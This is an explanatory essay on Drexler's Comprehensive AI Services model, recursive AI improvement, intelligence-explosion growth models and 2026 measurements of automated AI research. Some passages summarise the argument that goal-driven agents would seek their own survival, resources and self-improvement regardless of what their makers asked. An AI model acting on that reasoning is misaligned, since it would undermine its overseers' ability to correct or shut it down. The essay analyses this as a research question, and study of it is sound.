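# Recursive technology improvement in Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model

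## What Drexler claimed, and the view he opposed

Recursive technology improvement is a process in which AI tools help build better AI tools, which help build the next ones, without any single system redesigning itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the usual picture of runaway AI, in which one machine repeatedly rewrites its own code to become more intelligent. He argued that AI research and development consists of tasks that AI can take over piece by piece, and that the results feed back into the research. Progress could then become very fast, and AI could come to do anything people can do, without anyone building a general, self-improving agent. Drexler called the outcome Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

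Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing superintelligence* at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Between December 2016 and November 2018 he shared the text as a series of Google Docs, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. The institute then published them together as a technical report, which Oxford's catalogue dates to 1 January 2019 and lists only as "Reviewed (other)" for peer review status. The report still reads like a set of replies, and in much of it Drexler writes as if the reader already knows the view he opposes. Its forty sections overlap, and in the preface he apologised for making only a modest effort to harmonise their terms.

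### The classic account of an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He believed that human survival depended on building the first such machine early. He also saw the danger, and added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

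Good wrote of machines that design other machines, so this argument does not require a machine to alter itself. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, but he expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought that people would probably make it in their own image.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the idea of self-rewriting to prominence. He coined the term "seed AI" for a program that can change its own architecture as well as learn new things. A human programmer can make innovations in a day that evolution could not have found in billions of years. But people cannot rewrite the algorithms in their own heads, so they improve their tools and knowledge with the same brains as before. An AI that understood its own workings could improve its ability to make further improvements, which would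 create an unprecedented feedback loop.

Yudkowsky thought self-modification alone was not enough for full recursive self-improvement, which also requires a system to get better at improving itself. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, changed some of its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding rules. The changes helped and led to a few more, but then the improvements stopped. Yudkowsky thought the program was far too weak a designer to keep going.

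Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the institute where Drexler worked, put the argument in more general terms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, his model appears as a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort spent on making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose recalcitrance stays constant. If outside engineers supply a steady effort, intelligence rises linearly. If the system itself supplies most of the effort, and supplies more as it grows more intelligent, the rate of growth depends on the level already reached, and growth becomes exponential. Falling recalcitrance would make growth faster still. But if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the extra effort only offsets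 the extra difficulty, and growth is linear again.

Bostrom called the point beyond which improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions", rather than by the work of others, "crossover". *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of an ordinary company far from crossover, where improvements feed back only slightly. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Bostrom expected a machine at about the human level to attract enough interest and investment to reach crossover. He thought that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades or longer.

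The equation does not specify what does the improving. These writers expected it to be an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts in the world in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky thought the loop was strongest when the designer and the design were the same thing. Bostrom, like the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argued that more intelligence, more resources and its own survival would help a system reach almost any long-range goal. An agent would therefore have a motive to improve itself, whatever its makers had asked of it.

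In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that when people first thought about advanced AI, they had no examples to study, so they started from the one kind of intelligent system they knew, the human being. They removed the human details and arrived at a rational agent that maximises some measure of value. This explanation is plausible and fits Good's remark about man's "own image", but it does not refute the argument about goals. That argument holds for any system with open-ended goals, however unlike a person it is, so Drexler had to show that highly capable AI does not need such goals.

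### Services, and the translator that knows everything

Drexler started from the concept of a "service", which he defined as a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another piece of software. In a self-driving car, for example, perception and route planning are services to the rest of the car. Services typically aim for bounded results and use bounded resources and time. Some intelligent behaviour is not a service, since an autonomous system might act for no client.

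Drexler called the opposing picture the AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence". This is one general system that acts autonomously, pursues goals in the world and modifies itself. It contains both its abilities and the means of gaining new ones. In CAIS, these functions are divided among an expandable collection of separate services, some of which develop AI systems while others do the work that people want done. The collection still includes agents. In his talk, Drexler readily called an autonomous car an agent because it plans and makes decisions. He objected to centring the account of AI on one all-purpose agent.

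Machine translation was his main example. A translator takes in one text and puts out another, and then the task is over. To do this very well, it needs broad knowledge, such as chemistry for a chemistry textbook, or history, sport and human motives for a novel. In 2016, Google's researchers trained one network of 278 million parameters to handle twelve language pairs, and found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal representations whichever languages were involved. Drexler took this as evidence that the network represented meaning in a form largely independent of any particular language. A future translator might have superhuman knowledge of the whole world and still use it only to turn one text into another. Optimising the system for quality and efficiency would, if anything, narrow it further, because computation used for anything but translation would be wasted.

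The training examples, the measure of success and the limits on computing power together defined the task, so nobody had to define translation formally to get this result.

The translation example shows that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. Drexler left open how many other tasks are like translation. He also warned that the same understanding of the world could bring enormous risks if autonomous corporations applied it to unconstrained profit-making. The translator's safety therefore comes from its narrow task, and the example does not yet show that most valuable work is similarly narrow.

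### Learning, development and self-improvement

Good and Bostrom both defined superhuman intelligence by what a system can do. Drexler objected that the word "intelligent" covers both learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert would still be brilliant at the work. Learning and competence nearly always occur together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that performs the task without learning from it. Even in reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to shape a system's behaviour, the trained system can run without them.

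A highly capable system can be fixed, in which case it will not change into something its makers did not test. Someone who assumes that competence entails learning will conclude that any such system must keep changing and so may pose that risk. General learning ability also does not make a system already good at everything. A perfectly general learning method could learn anything, but each skill would still need its own data, time and computing power.

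A related distinction is between developing a system and using it. Building a translation system can take vast amounts of data and computation, but the finished system doesn't need to contain the machinery that built it. Keeping development outside the product lets engineers test a stable version before they release it. It also lets them pool experience. For example, a central team can collect data from a fleet of self-driving cars that covers millions of miles a day, train a better version, and send it to every car, so the cars improve without any of them improving itself.

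Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI research. Devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips are different, loosely connected jobs, and none requires competence at everything. Suppose a program searches for better network designs, and developers use what it finds to build, among other things, a better search program. This use of AI technology to improve AI technology is recursive technology improvement. In recursive self-improvement, a single system redesigns itself and thereby becomes better at redesigning. Drexler's point was that no single part of recursive technology improvement corresponds to that "self".

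One could reply that whether a system improves itself depends on where its boundary is drawn. If the system is a whole laboratory, including its models, tools and staff, then it is improving itself. Drexler partly conceded this when he allowed that it may be natural to call a process self-modification if new code automatically replaces old code. But he answered that drawing a boundary around a process does not simplify what is inside. To count as an AGI agent, the parts must also form one tightly integrated system that acts independently. The classic writers' own concepts leave some room for Drexler's model. *Superintelligence 6* rephrases Bostrom's crossover as the point where "the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs", and a loose network of research tools could meet that condition as well as a single mind could.

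### How a collection of services can be general

Drexler argued that general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. For AI that people use as a tool, a capability is a potential service, so he described general artificial intelligence as the service of developing new services. Including this service was his solution to the problem that a list of services, however long, will always omit some task and so does not look like general intelligence.

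A client might ask for something that no existing system can do. Some services would interpret the request and ask for clarification. Others would suggest an implementation, build it, test it, and later monitor it and upgrade it based on users' feedback. The result would be a new service, and neither it nor any of the systems that built it would need to be general. Drexler described the structure as "loopy, not infinite": service-developing systems are themselves services that other such systems can improve, so they don't need an endless chain of developers behind them.

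He summed this up by saying that the C in CAIS plays the role of the G in AGI. "Comprehensive" here describes the direction of development. The report often uses the word "asymptotically". When an audience member at the 2018 talk asked what it meant, Drexler admitted that he was probably abusing the term, and said he meant that scope and skill keep increasing towards some arbitrary limit.

Drexler defines CAIS to include any service that AI could provide, so no AGI agent could do something that CAIS could not. He said that anyone who claims otherwise has either misunderstood the model or rejects it as infeasible or incoherent. A complete collection of services would be general by definition, but the definition doesn't establish whether people can assemble and coordinate such a collection, or whether it would work as well as one integrated system.

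### A different mechanism for the same explosion

Drexler called the intelligence explosion a "quite general and plausible concept" and argued that automating AI research is the most direct route to one. He rejected the assumption that the feedback must run through a self-transforming agent. He thought this assumption encouraged complacency, because people who found such an agent far-fetched felt free to dismiss the explosion too. In his account, the automation of AI research was already under way in 2019 and needed no breakthrough to start. Later writers have often framed the question as he did. The research organisation Forethought, for instance, asks whether AI systems that fully automate AI research could set off an explosion through software progress alone.

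Drexler (2019) described his model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico. He claimed that AI already advances through increasingly automated research and already reaches people as services. He recommended that developers keep to this pattern because he believed it was safer than building AGI agents and no slower. He considered it fortunate that his advice matched existing practice, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the direction their work is already taking.

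Drexler's description and his advice can fail separately. If companies build general autonomous agents anyway, the description is wrong about those companies, but the advice might still be good. Drexler himself thought it likely that someone would build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because CAIS would make them easier to build and many people want to build them.

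## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

Drexler's case for rapid progress starts with a three-step argument. Advances in AI will make it possible, bit by bit, to automate and speed up every task that people do. People do the tasks in AI research and development (R&D) that AI cannot yet do. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every task in AI R&D.

The argument is valid, and its second step is little more than a definition. It depends almost entirely on the first step, which Drexler marked "by hypothesis". He was writing for people who already took advanced AI seriously, and he showed them that they could not consistently expect AI to do every other kind of work but leave AI research to people. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be good at choosing which research problems to work on can reject the first step, and the other two give them no reason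 to accept it.

Someone could accept all three and still not know how fast progress would be. Drexler said that his model assumes no particular pace or sequence of automation, and the argument also leaves out cost. AI might take over coding now and the choice of experiments in forty years. It might cost more than a researcher's salary for some tasks, or speed up every task by just 5%. All of these outcomes fit the conclusion as well as an intelligence explosion does.

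### The research loop

Drexler described AI development as a pipeline. Researchers look for general principles, which yield components such as algorithms, network designs and training methods. Developers combine these components with existing systems, train the result on data for a particular task, measure how well it performs and revise it. In this way they can build systems that do exploratory research, as well as AI builders, which do development work themselves. AI builders made with the components from one round of research then help with the next round.

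People can remain at any point in the loop, though Drexler expected them to move from technical work towards describing tasks and judging results. He called the process "asymptotically recursive" because each round of progress depends more on the products of earlier rounds as the human share of the work shrinks towards zero. That share need never reach zero, and the recursion can begin without crossing any threshold. Drexler worried that people who thought only about full automation, which seemed distant, would overlook how much partial automation could speed up further automation.

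Drexler's own examples date from 2017. Zoph and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for better network designs, Bello and colleagues used it to find better rules for adjusting a network during training, and Jaderberg and colleagues automated the choice of training settings. A person still had to define the range of options each program searched, and Drexler expected new search ranges and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he thought even narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

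He claimed that this loop could raise AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". Elsewhere he claimed that AI development could reach a pace with "no obvious limits". The first claim could be true without the second. Suppose a team needs 1,000 hours of human work and a month on a computing cluster for each improvement. If automation cuts the human work to one hour but each improvement still takes a month on the cluster, progress per hour of human effort rises a thousandfold, but the team still makes only twelve improvements a year.

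Drexler offered no mathematical model of the pace. Two simple models, neither of them his, show what the claim about pace requires.

### Slow steps

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for computers that split up their work, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If 90% of research runs 100 times faster, the whole runs about 9.2 times faster. Speeding up that 90% by 1,000 times instead raises the overall speedup only to about 9.9. The overall speedup can never pass 10, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before.

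This ceiling applies only while a tenth of the work stays slow. If AI takes over most of that tenth and leaves 1%, the ceiling rises to 100, and a hundredfold gain on the other 99% makes the whole about 50 times faster. Amdahl's law therefore limits the speedup at each stage of automation but doesn't prevent further stages, which Drexler's model allows. Progress then depends on how soon AI can do the tasks that are hardest to automate, and the three-step argument does not establish that.

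The law also assumes that the amount of research work is fixed, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work.

### Whether each doubling comes sooner

Let A stand for the capability of AI and I for all the research done so far, and suppose that:

A = I^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. When total research doubles, capability doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that total research, I, grows at a rate equal to capability, A. Forethought has simulated a loop of this kind, keeping computing power constant and letting research labour grow in proportion to software quality.

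To double A, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). After each doubling, the systems doing the research are twice as capable, so research accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.5, that factor is about 0.79. If the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together take less than four more years, and capability in the model then becomes infinite. No real system does this, so r must eventually fall, and the practical question is how far capability rises before it does. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Bostrom's formula when recalcitrance is constant. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes more than 14 times as long as the first. This case also separates Drexler's two claims, since research in it needs no human effort and still slows down.

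Economists estimate r by comparing how fast AI software became more efficient with how fast research input grew, often measuring input by staff numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, presented a new estimate alongside earlier ones, including those by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The last column of the table below shows the result of the formula above for each central estimate.

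| Estimate | Basis | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

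Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated the effect of the higher estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If AI did all the research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

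Assuming that nothing else limits progress is a strong assumption. Computing power grew alongside staff numbers over the years these estimates cover, so an estimate that counts only staff credits staff with gains that came from computing power. Ho and Whitfill found that if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution to research, the returns fall to roughly a third of their earlier value, which puts them below 1. That would cut the language-model figure from 1.89 to 0.63, and each doubling would then take about one and a half times as long as the last.

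The formula A = I^r also assumes full automation. Tadepalli dropped this assumption and built a model in which the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, much as Drexler described. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and also becomes cheaper to run quickly enough. If the first condition fails, the remaining tasks slow overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If the second fails, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

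Tadepalli expressed each condition as a ratio that has to exceed 1. To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, and that length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. This gave a ratio of 3.45, while the ratio for running costs was only 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warned against reading that share as a probability. Running costs gave the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations.

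Drexler's argument is about automation spreading from task to task. If Tadepalli is right, that condition is easier to meet than getting more research from each unit of computing power.

### Computing power and other limits

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers does not supply it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, labour could largely replace computing power. In the other, which applies if useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, the two were strong complements, so a shortage of either would hold research back. Chan, Winter and colleagues thought it unclear whether experiments must grow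 in this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success.

Even moderate complementarity between research labour and computing power could limit how much automation speeds up progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a formula that economists commonly use for production with two inputs. Under a plausible assumption about how well labour can replace computing power, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times (exactly 2^5, or 32, if the two inputs have equal weight). That would still fit a decade of progress into four months, which most people would call an explosion. Forethought quotes the research organisation Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate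 of how strongly ideas and experiments depend on each other.

An episode at OpenAI fits the view that computing power is scarce and researchers have more ideas than they can test. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

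Some steps also take a long time no matter how many researchers work on them. Chan, Winter and colleagues noted that a large training run can last three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model with further training. The supply of computers can grow, and Drexler counted chip design among the tasks that AI would take over. But new chips need factories and data centres that take years to build, so better chip designs do little to relieve a shortage that lasts months.

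Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, listed seven possible obstacles to progress beyond human-level AI. Good training data may run out, and the demand for money, energy and chips may grow too fast. Today's neural networks may be the wrong approach, and research may get harder. Systems that learn from human concepts may fail to form new ones. Developers may have no reliable way to measure superhuman ability. Governments or companies may deliberately slow progress. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treated the importance of each obstacle as an open question.

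Genewein and colleagues addressed the growing difficulty of research by citing an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years and costs a great deal, whereas a company could run 20 times as many copies of an automated researcher within hours by taking computers off other jobs. This reply is convincing for the thinking that research involves, but they acknowledged that the copies would still have to run experiments.

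The obstacle they raise about new concepts is more speculative. They imagined a modern AI model trained only on writing from before Newton, and thought it highly unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to discover new concepts through physical experiments, the speed of those experiments limits how fast the whole loop can run.

The difficulty of measuring superhuman ability affects recursive improvement most directly. An automated developer needs to test whether its latest change improved the system, and a faulty test would lead it to build later systems on changes that did not help. People can make some of these judgements, but this slows the cycle of improvement.

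### What the measurements have found

A large gain in coding speed can bring a much smaller gain in release speed. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work behind a software release, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, developers then finish releases only about 1.3 times as fast.

For the same reason, the laboratories' own figures for code are a poor guide to the overall pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The researcher Thomas Kwa applied Amdahl's reasoning to it and pointed out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can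 raise even the output of code only by a limited amount. If coding had taken half of everyone's time, the limit would be a doubling. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work sped up too, or that engineers now write more code for each useful result.

Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such surveys are weak evidence: METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and METR's own research had shown how poorly people judge their gains from AI.

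Controlled tests show larger gains on narrower tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI system, with the goal and the checks set in advance. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

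OpenAI's figures show a similar division of work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Researchers ran more experiments than before, although they also had more computing power. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents produced. OpenAI said that the overall pace of progress would probably not increase as fast as these measures.

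Estimates differ on how much faster staff would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the gain it had observed among its staff. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that workers about five times as fast would be enough. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to twice its former pace.

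The best outside evidence on that pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores, which grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

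Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The reliance on benchmarks is another weakness. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned that benchmark scores may not reflect how much AI automates research in practice, and proposed that companies also track how researchers spend their time.

Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason step by step. METR's baseline begins just before that change, so it already includes most of that speedup. The recent acceleration is in addition to that, but another new training method could have contributed to it.

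Researchers also cannot tell from a doubled pace whether r is above 1. Forethought's simulation treats the initial speed-up from automation and the returns to later research as separate parameters. A laboratory with an r of 0.7 could double its pace when AI takes over much of the work and then gradually slow down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against an early slowdown. Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote that to estimate r, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

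## Whether the improvement loop needs an agent

The growth formulas are the same whether one machine redesigns itself or a thousand separate tools improve one another, so Drexler's claim that the loop needs no AGI agent has to rest on other arguments. He argued that people can build the loop without such an agent and that they would gain little by building an agent.

### Why Drexler thought agents unnecessary

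People already do AI research as a set of loosely connected jobs, with no single mind in charge. Drexler inferred that AI systems could take over these jobs one at a time and stay just as loosely connected. But the people who do these jobs today are themselves general, autonomous agents with goals. Their example shows that a research field can work without a central agent, but it doesn't show that all its parts can be narrow.

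Drexler also argued that one self-improving machine is no simpler than a whole industry of tools. Improving AI is research even when a single machine does it, so the machine would have to contain the equivalent of a fully automated research programme. It would also have to be tightly integrated and act independently, which makes it harder to build. If someone assumes that an unexplained breakthrough makes the machine possible, Drexler can assume that it also improves the separate tools.

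Language models damaged this argument more than any of the others. Training one network on a huge quantity of text produced translation, programming and medical question-answering, without anyone designing how these abilities fitted together. In 2019 it was still reasonable to think that engineers would have to build many abilities separately and then join them. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that a single system can have such broad abilities, and that this weakened his argument significantly, though in his view not decisively.

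He also argued that any technology that could produce a self-improving agent would speed up conventional research first. Before any system could redesign itself, weaker systems would have some of the same skill at AI development, and their developers would know how to run them and have plenty of ordinary research tasks to give them. Developers could still put the whole process inside one opaque system, but they would already have fast progress without doing so.

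This argument establishes the order in which comprehensive services and AGI agents arrive, but not how far apart. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) summarized Drexler's report on the forum LessWrong, and Wei Dai objected in the comments that most of Drexler's arguments show only that AGI agents won't arrive before comprehensive services, not that they will arrive later. If both become possible within a few months of each other, it matters little that the services were first.

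Drexler's remaining argument is that an AGI agent would offer customers nothing beyond what AI services could provide. People want particular results, such as a spacecraft design or good care for a patient, and no single result requires every skill. When new tasks require new skills, a service that develops services would supply them. Drexler expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition to encourage people to build AGI agents anyway, but he thought economic and military competition were stronger motives and did not in themselves require such agents.

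For the improvement loop to work without an agent, a collection of services has to be about as good and as cheap as an agent. Drexler cannot guarantee this by how he defines CAIS, and his critics focused on this weakness.

### Agents that choose what to learn

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more intelligent and more economically competitive than tool AIs. The essay replies to Holden Karnofsky's idea of "tool AI" rather than to CAIS. A tool AI calculates which action would be best but, unlike an agent, does not carry it out. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

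Gwern's economic argument is that people usually want a system to act for them. A traveller wants to reach the destination, and good directions are only a substitute. Requiring human approval for each step also slows a system down, by the logic of Amdahl's law, and can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

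This is a bigger problem for Karnofsky than for Drexler, because a service, such as Drexler's self-driving car, can act without asking permission. CAIS is at an economic disadvantage only if people insist on approving each step or customers want one system to pursue an open-ended goal for them, such as raising a company's profits.

Gwern put more weight on the argument about learning. A system that can choose its actions can choose which data to study, how long to work on a hard question and which experiment to run next. Statisticians who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop it after a fraction of the sample that a trial of fixed size would use. An AI that makes these choices should likewise learn more from the same resources than one that learns from whatever data people give it.

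Gwern also offered a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, as a tool does, so it matches the tool when acting is useless and does better when acting helps. He added that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses.

Those conditions are hard to meet. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a company chooses between systems it can afford to train and test. On a fixed budget, a narrower system may well be better at its own task. And even if every agent beat every tool, one agent might not beat a collection of services that includes agents.

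Readers of Drexler's report soon raised Gwern's argument against CAIS, that AI gains from agency. Shah replied that separate services can improve cognition. One service can look for better network designs while another selects training data, and all the others benefit. Drexler's examples from 2017 support this reply, because he counted programs that search for network designs and training settings as research tools, while Gwern listed that kind of search among the gains from agency.

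Shah's reply works for choices that developers can separate from the task, such as the design of a network before training begins. It is less convincing for choices that arise during the work. A researcher who gets a strange result decides what to measure next from everything learned so far, and a separate service would need all of that information to decide equally well. The reply also does not address the economic argument, so Drexler has to answer that one by letting services act. Shah agreed with Gwern overall and expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

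### When one trained system replaces many parts

Shah's own objection was about those boundaries. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system on the final result instead of building and training its parts separately. Shah pointed out that end-to-end training had already beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language, and thought robotics was going the same way. Modular systems tend to come first because they work with less computing power. As computing power, data and model size grow, integrated systems gradually replace them. Shah could therefore accept most of Drexler's account of the near future and still expect an AGI agent to outperform CAIS at most tasks once somebody could build one.

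Drexler devoted a section of his report to end-to-end training, which he called powerful but bounded in scope. He thought developers could best build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones. As Shah summarised the argument, most complex tasks contain several subtasks that hardly interact, so splitting up the tasks makes the whole more efficient and general.

Drexler also answered by email, and Shah published parts of the exchange with his permission. Drexler wrote that people expect agents to be more integrated, flexible or efficient because hiding the mechanism in a box creates an "illusion of simplicity". He added that optimising a system for a bounded task usually constrains it, as with the translator.

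The point about optimisation concerns an integrated system's goals, whereas Shah's objection concerned its performance. Shah later separated the two questions. He and Drexler disagreed about whether systems would stay modular and transparent, but they may have been much closer on whether an opaque, integrated system would pursue long-term goals. Shah found it reasonable to expect systems that specialise in bounded tasks and don't search for long-term plans, though he still worried that training might produce a system containing its own optimiser. End-to-end training could therefore outperform modular design everywhere without putting an AGI agent in the loop. Developers could then no longer inspect and test each part separately, which was one of the main advantages Drexler claimed for services.

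A commenter called jvmncs imagined an arrangement in between, where a language model serves several text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator. Each of these passes its errors back to the language model, which learns from all of them. Customers would still see separate services, but the developers would be training them partly as one system. Shah broadly agreed that there is a spectrum, and expected the shared model's internal representations to become harder for people to interpret as the services adapted to one another.

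### Strong services and weak ones

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) summed up his doubts as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but weak services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used his own essay as an example of why combining services is hard. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He accepted that an advanced system might have parts, as the brain has lobes, but he doubted designs in which people have to specify or even understand each part's role, because he expected training to find better divisions than people can. He also noted that people use the same mental faculties for most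 tasks. If services also need similar faculties, merging them may be more efficient.

The same problem arises with whatever service coordinates the others. This service needs broad knowledge of the world to choose among them, and it may have to carry out a complicated plan over a long time. Ngo doubted that it would stay bounded the way a translation service does. He guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinating service into smaller services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version can compete.

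Ngo did not estimate how powerful a service must be before it becomes hard to make safe, or how weak it must be before it becomes hard to combine with others. Services of middling power might be both safe and capable enough. The companies that build language models now use very capable general models instead, even for routine jobs.

### A model that helps to train its successor

Suppose a laboratory has a general language model, version 1, which can plan, edit files and run programs. A researcher asks it to make the training code for version 2 faster. Version 1 divides the work among several copies of itself, collects their results and proposes changes, which the researcher approves. The laboratory then trains version 2, tests it and uses it in place of version 1 to help develop version 3.

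Much of this fits Drexler's model. The job leaves Version 1's trained network unchanged, so the system hasn't rewritten itself. A separate training run produces Version 2, and developers can test it before anyone uses it. This is close to what Drexler meant when he wrote that "stable systems build stable systems".

The companies' descriptions can make the process sound more like self-improvement than it is. According to *The Recursive Loop*, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that its GPT-5.3-Codex model had been "instrumental in creating itself", partly because it had debugged its own training runs. A finished model can't work on the training that produces it, so even in this case an earlier or partly trained version must have done the debugging that helped produce the finished one.

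A fixed network can still change its behaviour. Shah noted that a trained system with external memory may keep learning and planning while it works. A coding agent that keeps notes from one job to the next therefore has some of the ability to change that Drexler wanted to confine to development.

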